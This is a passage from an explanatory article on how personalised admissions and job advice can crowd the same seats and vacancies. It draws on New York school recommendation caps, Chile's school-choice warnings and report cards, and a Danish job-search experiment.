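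The table shows what happens in the example if extra students rated High add the program to the top of their lists.

| Extra students | Students rated High competing for 100 seats | High students accepted | Medium students accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 100% | 50% |
| 25 | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 105 | 95% | 0% |
| 75 | 150 | 67% | 0% |

The first 25 extra students take seats only from students rated Medium, whose chance of admission falls from 50% to zero. After that, the students rated High compete with one another. With 75 extra students, the program rejects a third of the applicants who saw a 99% chance.

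Under deferred acceptance, a rejected student is considered for the next program on her list. If she only added a program and kept the rest, the bad advice does her little harm beyond the disappointment. But advice can do more harm when students change their applications in other ways.

Kenny Peng and co-authors examined changes to students' applications and undermatching in a 2026 paper in *Nature Cities*, which Chiang and colleagues summarise. Undermatching occurs when a student could have got into a program that was at least as close to home and scored higher on measures such as academic performance, if she had applied. Black, Hispanic and low-income students undermatched more than others, and the gaps were largest among students with the most competitive applications. For each student, the researchers found the change to her application that would have improved her result most if nobody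 else had changed anything. But when many simulated students made these changes at once, many of them didn't match to any program.

This is the two-town problem with a stricter limit on capacity. In New York, a student can miss out on every program on her new list if students with higher priority have just added the same programs. The city then places her, taking into account the distance from her home and the other programs she applied to.

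### Recommending every suitable program

Chiang and colleagues worked with the city's school system to reduce undermatching without causing this kind of congestion. They focused on 240 middle schools that send few students to high-performing high schools, as measured by graduation rates, college readiness and safety. These middle schools supply 34% of the city's incoming high school students but only 11.5% of students at the high-performing schools. Yet more than half of their students had a High chance of getting into at least one suitable program within 45 minutes of home, which suggests that many could have got in but didn't apply.

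The obvious remedy is to tell each student about all of these programs. A simulation tested this with the 2024–25 applications and 56 programs. Each student received a recommendation for every program that was within 45 minutes, was rated High for her and had taken fewer than 2% of the students from her middle school. This produced 26,325 recommendations for 11,417 students. The simulation then picked some students at random to be adopters, added one recommended program to the top of each adopter's list and ran the match again.

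The acceptance rate for students rated High fell below 80% at 7 of the 56 programs with 20% adoption, and at 15 with 50% adoption. A large share of the adopters had chosen programs that filled up. With 20% adoption, only 70% of adopters got into the program they had added, and programs rejected nearly 700 students whose chances the city had rated High. With 50% adoption, only 45% of adopters got in.

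The students with the fewest options lost most. With 20% adoption, the acceptance rate was 91.3% among adopters who had at least five suitable programs but 51.6% among those who had only one. Each adopter added just one program, so the difference isn't due to some applying to more places. Students with a single suitable program tend to live near others in the same position, so the advice directs them all to the same program, while students with five options spread out among them. Of the 56 programs, only Bronx Latin was in the Bronx, and it was the only suitable program for 1,304 students.

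Personal recommendations still did much better than a common list. In earlier New York trials, researchers gave every student at a middle school the same information about high schools. J-PAL's *Leveling the Playing Field for High School Choice* reports that this made students less likely to rank a school with a low graduation rate first. When Chiang and colleagues simulated a common list of all the nearby high-performing programs, 41 of the 56 programs rejected more than half of the students who followed it, compared with five under personal recommendations. The real trials used more careful lists, which covered programs of varying selectivity and came with guidance on including safe choices.

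### A limit on recommendations for each program

The researchers' solution begins with a rule about acceptance. Let $H_j$ be the number of students rated High who compete for a seat at program $j$, and $A_j$ the number of them whom it accepts. The recommendations are safe if

$$\frac{A_j}{H_j} \ge L \qquad \text{for every program } j.$$

The researchers set $L$ at 0.80 in their simulations and 0.95 in the real trial.

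They couldn't search directly for the best safe recommendations, because students need advice before they submit their lists, and the effect of the advice depends on those lists. Instead, they first used the previous year's lists to find a cap on how many students they could recommend each program to, then distributed the new year's recommendations within these caps.

The search for the caps works as follows:

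1. Set every cap so high that it has no effect.
2. Distribute recommendations among last year's students within the caps.
3. Simulate which students adopt a recommendation, and run the match with their new lists.
4. At each program that breaks the rule, lower the cap to the largest number that satisfies it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no cap changes.

The repetition is necessary because the caps affect one another. If a lower cap takes one program off a student's list of recommendations, she becomes more likely to adopt one of the others. In practice the researchers also let caps rise again, because a program can break the rule in one simulation by chance. A full search for 56 programs took about 24 hours.

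The program with 100 seats can take 30 extra students if $L$ is 0.95. Suppose each student who is recommended this program gets no other recommendation. Then the program can be recommended to at most 150 students if 20% of them adopt the recommendation, or 75 if 40% do.

The second stage decides who gets the recommendations. Let $k_i$ be the number that student $i$ receives. The software maximises

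$$\sum_i \sqrt{k_i}$$

within the caps, and recommends only suitable programs. The square root gives less credit for each further recommendation to the same student. Suppose a Bronx program and a Manhattan program can each take one more recommendation. The Bronx program is the only suitable one for Ana, while both suit Ben. Giving both to Ben scores 1.41, but giving the Bronx program to Ana and the Manhattan program to Ben scores 2.

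The researchers proved that any function that keeps rising, but by less each time, leads to the same set of best allocations as the square root. These allocations give as many students as possible a first recommendation, then as many as possible a second, and so on.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Chiang and colleagues also proved that the method comes close to the largest possible number of matches. Let $M(X)$ be the number of students who match to a suitable program under a set of recommendations $X$, and let $q(k)$ be the probability that a student with $k$ recommendations adopts one. If $X^*$ is the method's choice and $X$ any alternative within the caps, then

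$$\mathbb{E}[M(X^*)] \;\ge\; L\sum_i q(k_i^*) \;\ge\; L\sum_i q(k_i) \;\ge\; L\,\mathbb{E}[M(X)].$$

The first step holds because programs accept at least a share $L$ of adopters. The second holds because spreading recommendations widely produces the most adopters. The third holds because only adopters can match to these programs, so there can't be more matches than adopters. With $L = 0.95$, the method achieves at least 95% of the best result possible with recommendations that respect safe caps.

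The proof relies on several assumptions:

- A student adopts at most one recommendation and puts it at the top of her list. Her chance of adopting one rises with the number she receives, but by less each time.
- Nobody applies to a suitable program without a recommendation.
- Every program satisfies the rule before any recommendations go out.
- Raising a program's cap never reduces congestion there and never increases it elsewhere.
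- The simulation correctly shows whether a program satisfies the rule on average.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are false in New York. In the trial, 10.5% of students in the control group ranked a program they would have been recommended, even without an email. Fewer than a quarter of the students who ranked a recommended program put it first. Ranking it lower reduces the risk of overfilling, because a student who gets into a program higher on her list never competes for the recommended one. The practical version of the search also judges a program by one random simulation at a time instead of an average. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect the method to work, but it doesn't guarantee a 95% acceptance rate for real applicants.

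### Three ways to distribute recommendations

The simulations compared the full method, called "balanced" in the table, with two simpler ones. The unrestricted method recommends every suitable program to every student. The capped method makes as many recommendations as the caps allow, without trying to spread them across students. The researchers calculated separate caps for each adoption rate, with an acceptance target of 80%.

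| Adoption rate | Method | Students who get advice | Adopters accepted | Students matched to a recommended program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Unrestricted | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| 20% | Capped | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| 20% | Balanced | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |
| 50% | Unrestricted | 11,417 | 45% | 2,589 |
| 50% | Capped | 4,608 | 92% | 2,130 |
| 50% | Balanced | 6,227 | 80% | 2,515 |

At 20% adoption, the balanced method made 10,000 fewer recommendations than the unrestricted one but got 147 more students into a recommended program. It also led to about 220 rejections of adopters, compared with nearly 700 under the unrestricted method. At 50% adoption, the unrestricted method produced slightly more matches, but about 3,100 adopters were rejected, compared with 600 under the balanced method. The main benefit of the caps is therefore that far fewer students follow a recommendation and are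 rejected.

Caps alone produced the fewest matches, even though nearly every adopter got in. They give some students several recommendations, though each student adopts only one, and leave others with none.

The balanced method raised the acceptance rate from 51.6% to 76.2% for adopters with one suitable program, and from 91.3% to 95.8% for those with five or more. The gap between the two groups is still large, at 19.6 percentage points. The 76.2% rate is below the 80% target. This can happen because the rule covers everyone rated High at a program, and the students with recommendations can be accepted at a lower rate than the rest.

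Distributing recommendations more fairly did little for the most isolated students, because they had no second suitable school. About 630 of the students who had only Bronx Latin lived in zip codes where nobody had another suitable program. Capped recommendations got nine students from these zip codes into Bronx Latin, and balanced ones got 25.

Every student who gains a seat at a full program takes it from another student. In the simulation of the balanced method with 20% adoption, the average acceptance rate for students rated Medium fell from 63.8% to 49.0%. Chiang and colleagues note that the Medium label remained accurate at most programs, but this is a weak test because the label covers any chance between 1% and 99%, so a student's chance can fall by 15 points while the label stays accurate.

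The students who gained seats were somewhat poorer than those who lost them. About 86% qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, compared with 76% of those who lost seats. The researchers and the school system chose to protect students rated High, but others could reasonably have chosen differently.

### The 2025 trial

The school system tested the method during the 2025–26 admissions round. It emailed parents a list of nearby, high-performing programs where their child had a High chance. To be cautious, the researchers used 15 programs, none in the Bronx or Staten Island, and set the caps to keep acceptance at 95% or more even if 40% of students adopted a recommendation.

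The researchers randomly assigned middle schools to have none, half or all of their eligible students receive emails, as in a saturation design. The treatment group had 444 students and the control group had 822. To find out which programs the control students would have been recommended, they reran the allocation with the two groups swapped.

| Outcome | Treatment | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
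| Ranked a recommended program | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Matched to a recommended program | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |

The emails clearly changed some applications. The evidence that they changed students' matches is weaker, because a difference this large could fairly easily arise by chance. The two groups' final schools also had similar graduation rates. Congestion doesn't explain the drop from 16.4% to 5.6%, because all the other students who ranked a recommended program got into a program they preferred to it.

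Only 25 treated students competed for a seat in a program the researchers had recommended to them, and none was rejected.

In a small survey after the deadline, 25 of 42 treated families said they had read the email, and 11 of those 25 said it had affected their decisions. The most common reason families gave for not adding a program was that its subject didn't interest their child. Recommendations based only on school performance, distance and the chance of an offer don't account for a child's interests.

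### Why the absence of rejections proves little

The trial was too small to create congestion. Twenty-five students competing for seats at 15 programs is fewer than two per program, and some would have applied without an email. If the difference in matches is real, the emails led roughly ten more students to match with recommended programs. In the control group, 27 of the 28 students who competed for a seat in a recommended program got one, so hardly anyone would have been rejected even without caps.

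The caps also removed few recommendations. Treated students had 1.65 suitable programs on average, and the emails recommended 1.60 of them. The trial therefore provides evidence about whether families respond to personal recommendations, but almost none about whether the caps work. Even taken alone, 25 acceptances out of 25 are compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 11%, more than twice the 5% that the researchers were willing to allow.

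Randomising by middle school can show whether students pass the advice on to classmates, but not whether they compete for seats, because each high school takes students from both treated and untreated middle schools.

The recommendations may have spread by word of mouth. In middle schools where half of the eligible students got emails, the other half were 8.4 percentage points more likely to rank one of the recommendations they would have received than students at middle schools without emails (p = 0.044). Chiang and colleagues warn that this could be noise, since the estimate relies on few students and on differences between schools. If the effect is real, the caps are too loose, because they count only the students who receive a recommendation and not the friends they tell.

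### Guessing the adoption rate wrong

A cap works well only if the adoption rate used to calculate it is accurate. Suppose the designers of the example program expect 20% adoption and send 150 recommendations. If half of the students adopt, 75 extra applicants arrive instead of 30, and the acceptance rate for students rated High falls to 67%. If the designers expect 40% adoption, they send only 75 recommendations. If only 20% of those students adopt, 15 extra applicants arrive, and the advice helps half as many students as it safely could.

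Chiang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated many combinations of expected and actual adoption. Underestimating adoption makes the High label unreliable, while overestimating it wastes seats. They chose an expected adoption rate of 40% for the trial because the school system cared most about families' trust in the labels.

The guess was far too high. Of the treated students, 16.4% ranked a recommended program, but judging by the control group, most of them would probably have done so anyway, and the emails added only about six percentage points. That increase is the better guide for setting caps, because last year's lists already include the students who apply without advice. In the example, a cap of 75 would bring in about five extra students, although the program has room for 30.

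Basing much larger caps on this figure would be risky. The trial used emails to parents, but the researchers had also considered text messages and recommendations inside the application website. Families may be much more likely to follow advice they see while building their lists.

### Changes from year to year, and the limit set by seats

Last year's match can also be a poor guide to this year's. The researchers' simulator reproduced 98.2% of the 2024–25 results it was built on, but only 88.6% of the 2025–26 results. Missing data about which students came from low-income families may explain some of the decline.

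When the researchers recalculated the programs' caps with the new applications, most stayed broadly similar, but 4 of the 15 fell to zero. At those four programs, the acceptance rate for students rated High had dropped below 95% before the simulation added any recommendations, so the label, which is supposed to mean at least 99%, was already unreliable. Applications to the four programs seem to have increased, perhaps partly because the High labels attracted students. But seats and admission policies can also change between years, and nobody has separated these causes.

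Even perfect caps couldn't create more places. Jennifer Jennings, a sociologist at Princeton, told Gould that the admissions process was like musical chairs and that a public system should offer every student an excellent seat. Chiang and colleagues estimated what better recommendations could achieve with the existing seats. They assumed that every student who received a recommendation adopted one, and set the caps to keep acceptance at 95%. Under those conditions, 873 of the 4,982 students with a suitable program among the 15 could match to one, compared with 42 who did in 2024–25. That would be a twentyfold increase, but more than 4,000 of these students would still go elsewhere. Admitting more of them would require adding seats or rejecting other students whose chances the city had rated High.

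## Chile: advice to whole school markets and the response of schools

New York's emails reached too few students to fill any school. Chile began warning families about their school applications nationwide in 2017, and researchers have since tested advice on whole local school markets there. Chile's central admissions system covers almost all public schools and the private schools that accept government vouchers. It uses deferred acceptance, and popular schools admit students mostly by lottery, after giving priority to siblings and a few other groups. In the 2025 round, 473,482 children applied. Of these, 53% got their first choice and 74% got some school on their list (Bravo, 2026, *Una década del Sistema de Admisión Escolar*).

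### Warnings about risky lists

A family that lists three popular schools can lose all three lotteries. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2021) found in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that families badly underestimate this risk. They used a government survey of 48,929 applicants, taken between the application deadline and the results. Applicants who faced any real risk put their chance of a place at 76% on average, but their actual chance averaged 44%. Over a third of all respondents had stopped adding schools because they expected to get into one already on their list.

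When a family submits a list, the admissions website therefore estimates the risk that it will end in no place. The software draws a full set of applicants at random from the lists that other families have already submitted, gives them lottery numbers and runs the match, repeating the process 500 times. If the risk is above 30%, a pop-up explains that many families want the same schools and suggests adding more schools to the list. Text messages repeat the warning before the deadline.

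New York bases its labels on the previous year's lists. Chile does so only for the first few days, so its estimates can reflect changes in demand during the month, including those that the warnings cause. The estimates were fairly accurate, though slightly too optimistic about the riskiest lists.

Arteaga and colleagues measured the effect by comparing families just above the 30% cutoff with families just below it. The warning led 21.6% of families to add at least one school. Those who added schools cut their risk by 15.5 percentage points, or 58%. Their children also enrolled in schools with value added 0.10 standard deviations higher, where value added is a school's own contribution to its pupils' test scores. Messages that encouraged families to add schools without mentioning risk had no effect.

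However, this comparison can't detect congestion, because families on both sides of the cutoff were applying to the same schools in the same year. If the warnings had made every school harder to get into, that would have affected both groups equally.

### A trial in whole local markets

In *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions*, Allende, Neilson and Ochoa (2025) designed a trial that could detect the effects of advising whole school markets. They used a clustering algorithm to group 379,460 applicants into local markets by home location and nearby schools, then randomly chose which markets would receive personalised advice. Every family received a general report on how admissions work. In the treated markets, families also received an email and a WhatsApp message listing schools within two kilometres, with their child's estimated chance of admission.

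Alongside the large trial, the researchers ran a small one in which treated families lived at least half a kilometre apart, so that they would rarely compete with one another. The difference between the two trials shows how much of the benefit disappears when neighbours get the same advice.

Treated families added schools and reordered their lists, and those whose lists were riskiest at the start reduced their risk most. Fewer children in treated markets than in untreated ones ended up without a place. The researchers detected no harmful congestion or harm to untreated neighbours. The small trial modestly overstated the reduction in risk.

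No other study of school advice has tested congestion so directly. But the researchers' November 2025 summary gives the direction of the effects without their size, so it is unclear how much congestion the trial could have missed. Christopher Neilson, who worked on both Chilean studies, also founded ConsiliumBots, the non-profit organisation that helped the ministry run the warnings.

Chiang and colleagues write that Neilson has documented congestion from Chile's information and recommendation tools. They cite his 2026 work *A Decade of Centralized School Choice Admission in Chile* but give no figures. Neilson's lecture on the same ten years, *AI Supported Digital School Choice* (2026), reports no such congestion.

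The two accounts may be compatible, because congestion can reduce a family's gain when its neighbours get the same advice and still leave everyone better off than without the advice. The modest gap between the small trial and the large one would fit this. It is unclear whether Chiang and colleagues meant this gap or something more serious.

### Why adding a school crowds less than switching to a better one

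When Chilean families add schools to their lists, they mostly put them at the bottom, so few of their children compete for seats at those schools. Suppose 100 families each have a 40% risk of getting no place at the schools already on their lists. If they all add the same school at the bottom, about 40 children will compete for its seats, compared with 100 if they all put it at the top.

The family can still gain a lot. If its current risk is $r$ and the added school would accept the child with probability $p$, the new risk is

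$$r(1-p).$$

With $r = 0.4$ and $p = 0.9$, the risk falls from 40% to 4%.

Chile also has many empty seats. In the average applicant's local market, 42% of seats were still unfilled after the main round, and Arteaga and colleagues found that most of the extra placements were at schools with empty seats, where an additional child displaces nobody. In New York, by contrast, more than half of the programs in the emails had turned applicants away the year before, so the designers capped the recommendations.

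The warning also changes fairly few families' lists. About 20% of Chilean applicants started with a risky list. If the warning leads a fifth of them to add a school, as it did for families near the cutoff, about 4% of all applicants will add one.

A warning helps little when applicants have no other school to add to their list. Neilson's lecture describes similar reports in two other countries. In Tacna, Peru, the reports lowered the risk of getting no place by 8 to 12 percentage points. In Manta, Ecuador, where schools are further apart and the WhatsApp campaign was weaker, they had little or no effect.

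Later tools in Chile name particular schools. *Designing Smart School Choice Recommendations* (2025) builds its suggestions around "sure alternatives", but a school remains one only while it has seats left. Another tool gives schools a profile with photos and videos on the admissions website. Neilson and Ochoa (2025) tested it with about 600 schools in *Digital School Profiles, Demand, and Equity in Centralized School Choice*, and Neilson reported in a lecture that each school gained three pupils. Many of these children would presumably have gone to another school nearby, so the policy is most useful if it favours schools with empty seats.

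Families without a place in the main round can apply again in a second round or take a leftover seat before the school year starts, and 97% of applicants enrol somewhere. Some of the children the warnings helped would therefore have found a school anyway, though later and with less choice.

### Report cards that changed where children went

Telling families which schools are best is riskier, because it sends them to the same few schools. But it may also give schools a reason to improve. *Approximating the Equilibrium Effects of Informed School Choice* (Allende, Gallego and Neilson, 2019, revised March 2026) studies both effects by combining an experiment with a model of the school market.

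The experiment took place in 2010, before Chile centralised school admissions, at 133 public preschools serving poor neighbourhoods. At parents' meetings in a randomly chosen group of these preschools, staff showed a short video about why the choice of school matters. They also gave each family a report card with the test scores, fees and locations of nearby primary schools. The study followed 1,832 parents.

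Families who had already enrolled their child didn't change schools. The others chose schools that were 0.2 km farther away on average and had value added about 0.10 standard deviations higher. They were also 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a school that charged fees.

In this second group, the children of treated families scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in both language and maths in fourth grade. They gained about as much on the university entrance exam, which they took between 2023 and 2025. They were no more likely to finish school or sit the exam.

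Better schools may not explain all of this. Children whose parents had already enrolled them also did better on the entrance exam, by 0.24 standard deviations in language and 0.29 in maths, although the report cards hadn't changed their choice of primary school. Allende, Gallego and Neilson suggest that the video may have led parents to get more involved in their children's education or to choose better schools later, which their model doesn't include.

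### The same report card for every family

The model covers 53 Chilean cities. Each family weighs a school's quality, measured by value added, against its price and its distance from home. The report card makes quality count for more, by an amount that the researchers chose to match the experiment. They then calculated what would happen if nearly every family received one. (The most educated families, who were too rare in the experiment, go without.)

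| What the model allows for | Gain for low-income families | Gain for all families |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited seats | 0.186 | 0.122 |
| Limited seats | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| Limited seats, and schools improve | 0.229 | 0.166 |
| The same, but quality costs 10% more | 0.147 | 0.057 |

With unlimited seats, the average quality of the schools that children from low-income families attend rises by 0.19 standard deviations. When the model assigns seats by lottery and deferred acceptance, popular schools fill up and the gain falls to 0.11. Averaged over all families, about half of the gain disappears. Untreated families lose slightly, because others take seats that their children would have had.

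So far this is ordinary congestion. What changes the result is that private schools in the model can choose their quality. Let $q$ be a school's quality, $s(q)$ the share of local children it attracts, $R$ its income per pupil after other costs, and $c$ the cost per pupil of one unit of quality. A school that wants the largest surplus maximises $s(q)(R - cq)$, which gives

$$q^* = \frac{R}{c} - \frac{s(q^*)}{s'(q^*)}.$$

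At quality $R/c$, the school would only break even. The second term, which economists call the markdown, is how far below that level the school can stay without losing too many pupils. The markdown is large when $s'$ is small, meaning that few families would leave over a drop in quality. Report cards shrink the markdown by making families more sensitive to quality. In the model, the median markdown falls from 0.65 to 0.42 before any school has reacted. A school whose markdown fell by that much would raise its quality by 0.23.

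A full school can't gain pupils by improving, but in the model it has another incentive to improve. Poor children come with a larger voucher and have priority at participating schools, so if the school improves, it can fill the same seats with pupils who bring in more money.

When schools respond in these ways, the gain for low-income families rises to 0.23, which is more than they would have gained with unlimited seats and no improvement in the schools. A small trial would then understate the benefit of advising everyone. In the two-town example it overstated the benefit, because town A only got more crowded as people arrived, whereas these schools get better when more families want quality. A report card based on last year's results would then underrate many of these schools.

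### What was measured and what the model supplies

The experiment measured how report cards changed families' choices and how their children later scored on tests. It was too small to fill schools or make them improve. Everything in the table comes from the model, and nobody has yet sent the report cards to whole Chilean cities and measured how the schools responded.

The model's estimates of how schools respond are based on data from 2,389 private schools between 2006 and 2015, but they assume that schools chose their quality in those years roughly as the formula describes. An estimated cost can reflect how expensive it is for a school to improve or how little its managers care about profit.

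The result is also sensitive to the cost of improving quality. If that cost is 10% higher, the gain for all families is 0.057, slightly less than if schools had not responded at all. Low-income families still gain 0.147, but that is less than the 0.186 they gain from demand alone. Costs are quite likely to rise, because schools that all try to improve at once will compete for the same good teachers, which would move the congestion from school places to the hiring of teachers.

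The effect to which the model is fitted is also uncertain. Among all 934 families who had not yet enrolled their child and whose school had a quality measure, the report card raised the quality of the chosen school by about 0.10. The researchers could include only 815 of these families in the model, mainly because the others lived in cities it did not cover. In that group the effect was 0.195, about twice as large. A model fitted to the smaller figure would presumably predict smaller gains throughout.

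Other assumptions make the model's estimates conservative. It holds the quality of public schools fixed, although they taught 36% of first-graders in 2016, and it allows no new schools to open. Allende, Gallego and Neilson also cite some direct evidence that schools react, from an experiment in Pakistan in which test scores rose and schools made changes after whole villages received report cards. But a village has only a few schools, so each faces much more pressure than a school in Santiago would.

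Schools can also respond by leaving the voucher system. Chile's reforms of the past decade banned publicly funded schools from selecting pupils, phased out their fees and required them to become non-profit. According to Neilson's lecture, 144 voucher schools became fully private between 2016 and 2019, after no more than seven in any of the ten years before. These schools were reacting to new rules rather than to advice, but a model in which schools can only improve would not have predicted their exit.

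Allende, Gallego and Neilson propose a trial in Santiago to measure how schools respond. They would divide the city into hexagons, randomly select half of them, and inform a quarter of the families in each selected hexagon. They would then see whether schools near the centres of those hexagons improve. The model predicts an improvement of about 0.05 standard deviations. The best design uses hexagons with a radius of four kilometres, since schools in smaller ones would draw too many pupils from across the boundary.

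### When more information leaves families worse off

The Chilean warnings work by making families search harder. *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets* (Escobar and Montes, 2025) shows how this can backfire when every school has more applicants than seats. In the model, families must visit schools to learn which ones they like, and visits take effort. Each school then ranks its applicants by its own lottery.

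Suppose every family lists $n$ schools and there are seats for a share $K$ of the children. A child gets no place only if all $n$ schools reject her, so the chance $r$ that any one school would reject her must satisfy

$$r^n = 1 - K.$$

Longer lists don't add seats, so $r$ has to rise with $n$. The table shows an example with invented numbers, in which there are seats for 75% of children, a family values each school at 0 to 100 points, and each visit subtracts 10 points.

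| Schools each family visits | Chance of rejection at each | Children with a place | Average value of the result | Value after the cost of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 63% | 75% | 43.1 | 13.1 |

Each school visit takes 10 points off a family's total. Families would do best if each visited one school, but if everyone else does that, a second visit gains a family about 19 points before the deduction. Other families reason the same way, and they stop only at three visits, because a fourth would add just 8 points. The average family is then 14 points worse off than if everyone had visited one school. The extra visits help children find schools that suit them better, which raises the average value, but by less than the added deductions.

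Now suppose that in half of all years there are seats for every child. If the ministry announces the number of seats each year, families visit two schools when there are enough seats and three when there aren't. If it announces nothing, a third visit is worth slightly less than 10 points on average, so they visit two every year. In years with a shortage, they then end up with 21.7 points instead of 13.1, and the same number of children get a place.

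Escobar and Montes prove that, in their model, revealing the exact number of seats every year is never best. The proof requires schools to be oversubscribed, and many in Chile are not. Escobar and Montes accept that warnings can help families find empty seats, but expect this benefit to run out as the advice reaches more people.

Naming each family's favourite school has the opposite effect in the model, because the family has less reason to keep searching. This works partly because families in the model have independent tastes, so their favourites are spread across many schools. If most families wanted the same school, naming it would not spread them out.

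Limiting the length of lists could also help. In the example, letting each family list only one school would raise the average result to 27.5. Neilson's lecture recommends against limiting families to short lists, because they then have to guess where they can get in instead of listing the schools they like. The example doesn't include this problem, since all its schools are equally hard to get into.

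Withholding information also has a drawback. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who knew less about their priority had more trouble working out how other people's choices affected their chances. The paper also notes that a student who searches further may find that a less popular school suits her better, which frees her seat at the popular one for somebody else. Escobar and Montes rule out this benefit by assuming that every school is full.

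## Job platforms: advice that sends people to the same vacancies

A job vacancy usually has room for only one person, while even the most popular school in New York or Santiago has dozens of seats. A website can suggest the same film to a million people without spoiling it for any of them, but if a job site suggests such a vacancy to fifty people and they all apply, at least 49 will be turned down.

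*ReCon* (Mashayekhi, Lijffijt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with four job seekers and four jobs. Each person gets a ranked list of all four jobs and applies to the top two. The lists aren't identical, but jobs A and B are the top two on every list, so they get four applications each and C and D get none. At most two people find work, although there was a job for everyone. Each list may still rank the jobs correctly for its reader, since A and B might suit all four people best.

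### Why similar people get the same advice

A recommender that learns from past behaviour treats people with similar records alike. If two cooks in the same town have the same experience and have looked at the same advertisements, it will tend to rank vacancies the same way for both. They are also the people most likely to compete for the same job. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily reduce this competition, because the better it identifies the best vacancy for a cook, the more consistently it will send cooks there.

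Collaborative filtering, a common recommendation method, can make this crowding worse. It recommends jobs that similar people have applied to, so a vacancy that already has many applicants may be shown to more people and attract even more applications.

Denmark's public employment service tried a simpler rule in an experiment reported in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023). For each occupation, the researchers found the five other occupations that unemployed people had most often moved into between 2013 and 2016. They also checked that these occupations had vacancies and didn't require very different qualifications. A job seeker who had listed waiting tables, for example, then saw up to three of the five. Suggestions for every unemployed waiter in the country were chosen from the same five occupations, based on data from years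 when nobody had seen such suggestions.

### Three kinds of advice for 92,000 people

The experiment covered all 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on 17 March 2019. They had to log in to the employment service's website at least once a week, and a panel on their main page showed each of them two cards. The researchers randomly chose who would see which cards:

- One group saw the recommended occupations, with links to vacancies in them.
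- Another saw the number of current vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations they had already listed.
- A third group saw both.
- The control group saw only general information about the website.

The vacancy count has a similar weakness to the recommendations. A waiter who reads that there are 200 vacancies nearby doesn't learn how many other waiters have just read the same thing.

The researchers used a saturation design, in which the share of job seekers who got advice varied by municipality. In ten of Denmark's 98 municipalities, nobody got advice. In 44 others, 60% of job seekers got one of the three kinds, and in the remaining 44, 90% did. Because people also look for work in neighbouring municipalities, the researchers calculated the share with advice across each person's own municipality and those bordering it. This share ranged from 10% to 91%.

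The advice looks nearly useless if the comparison ignores the shares. Over the following year, people with vacancy information worked 2.2% more hours than the control group. Recommendations had a small effect that faded after six months, and the two together had no clear effect. The table separates the regions and gives the extra hours worked in a year, compared with people without advice in the same kind of region. The average person in the experiment worked 779 hours.

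| Kind of advice | Under 50% advised | 50–75% advised | Over 75% advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | +76 | +3 | −13 |
| Vacancy information | +73 | +20 | −6 |
| Both | +52 | +4 | −10 |

Either kind of advice alone raised hours worked by about 9.5% and earnings by about 8.5% where under half of job seekers got advice. The gains disappeared where more than three-quarters got it. The small negative numbers in the last column are best read as no effect.

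If anything, people without advice earned slightly more when more of those around them had it. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share with advice raised their earnings by about 0.5%, though a difference this size could be due to chance (p = 0.079). They resemble the newcomers in the two-town example who stayed in town B and had less competition once others left for A.

### How many people should get the advice

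The researchers also fitted straight lines to these effects. Let $D$ be 1 for a person with advice and 0 for others, and let $T$ be the share of local job seekers with advice. Apart from adjustments for personal characteristics, the model for hours worked is

$$Y = \alpha D + \gamma T + \delta\,(D \times T).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the effect of advice when almost nobody else has it, $\gamma$ measures the spillover on people without advice, and $\gamma + \delta$ measures it on people with advice. For vacancy information, the estimates are $\alpha = 107$, $\gamma = 17$ and $\delta = -135$. When 20% of people have this information, they have an advantage of 80 hours over those without it. When 80% have it, there is no advantage.

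An employment service would want to know the effect on everybody. Averaged over the three kinds of advice, $\alpha$ is about 81 and $\delta$ about −109. A share $T$ of people gain $\alpha + \delta T$ hours from having advice, and everyone gains $\gamma T$, so the average change per job seeker is

$$T(81 - 109T) + 17T = 98T - 109T^2.$$

The average gain is largest when about 45% of job seekers receive the advice. The average job seeker then works 22 more hours a year, an increase of just under 3%. When 90% receive it, the gain is zero. The service would therefore do the most good overall by withholding the advice from more than half of the people it could help.

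The numbers are uncertain because the estimate of 17 hours for $\gamma$ could easily be due to chance. If advice has no effect on people who don't receive it, the largest average gain is 15 hours, at a share of 37%, and the gain disappears at 74%. In both cases the best share is well below full use, but the data are too imprecise to set an exact limit.

The size of the gain at low shares is also somewhat uncertain. In every municipality where anyone got advice, the researchers had assigned it to at least 60% of job seekers. A person with advice could therefore be in a region with a share below half only if their municipality bordered one of the ten where nobody got advice. Many of the people they were compared with lived in those ten municipalities, so the comparison is partly between places. Among people who were unemployed a year earlier, there were no significant differences between regions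 that would later have high and low shares, which makes it less likely that the places explain the result.

The researchers' short summary for IZA World of Labor gives the gain in hours and earnings as "more than 5%", which is more cautious than the 8.5–9.5% in the January 2023 paper. It reports the same loss of the benefit above 75%. According to Chiang and colleagues, the study appeared in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2026.

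### What the applications reveal

Danish job seekers have to register their applications on the website, so the researchers could see how people responded in the first four weeks. Those given recommendations sent slightly more of their applications to the recommended occupations and fewer to the occupations they had started with. Those given vacancy information concentrated more on the occupations they already had in mind. These opposing effects may explain why the two kinds of advice together did no better than either alone.

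All three groups moved towards occupations that had 7–8% more vacancies per job seeker before the experiment. To see whether this crowded those occupations, Altmann and colleagues calculated applications per vacancy in the occupations each person applied to. Their estimates imply that when hardly anyone else has recommendations, people with them face about half as many rival applications as people without. This advantage shrinks as the share of job seekers with recommendations grows, and above about 64%, people with recommendations face more competition than people without.

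This only partly fits the explanation that people with advice competed with one another. Most of the reversal happens because people without advice face less competition as the share rises. Between shares of 10% and 90%, the estimates imply that applications per vacancy fall by about half for people without advice and rise by only about 16% for people with it. Yet the working hours of people without advice hardly improved, while people with advice lost their whole gain. The measure of competition may be too coarse, since it counts applications by occupation and can't show whether people with advice were applying to the same few vacancies within an occupation.

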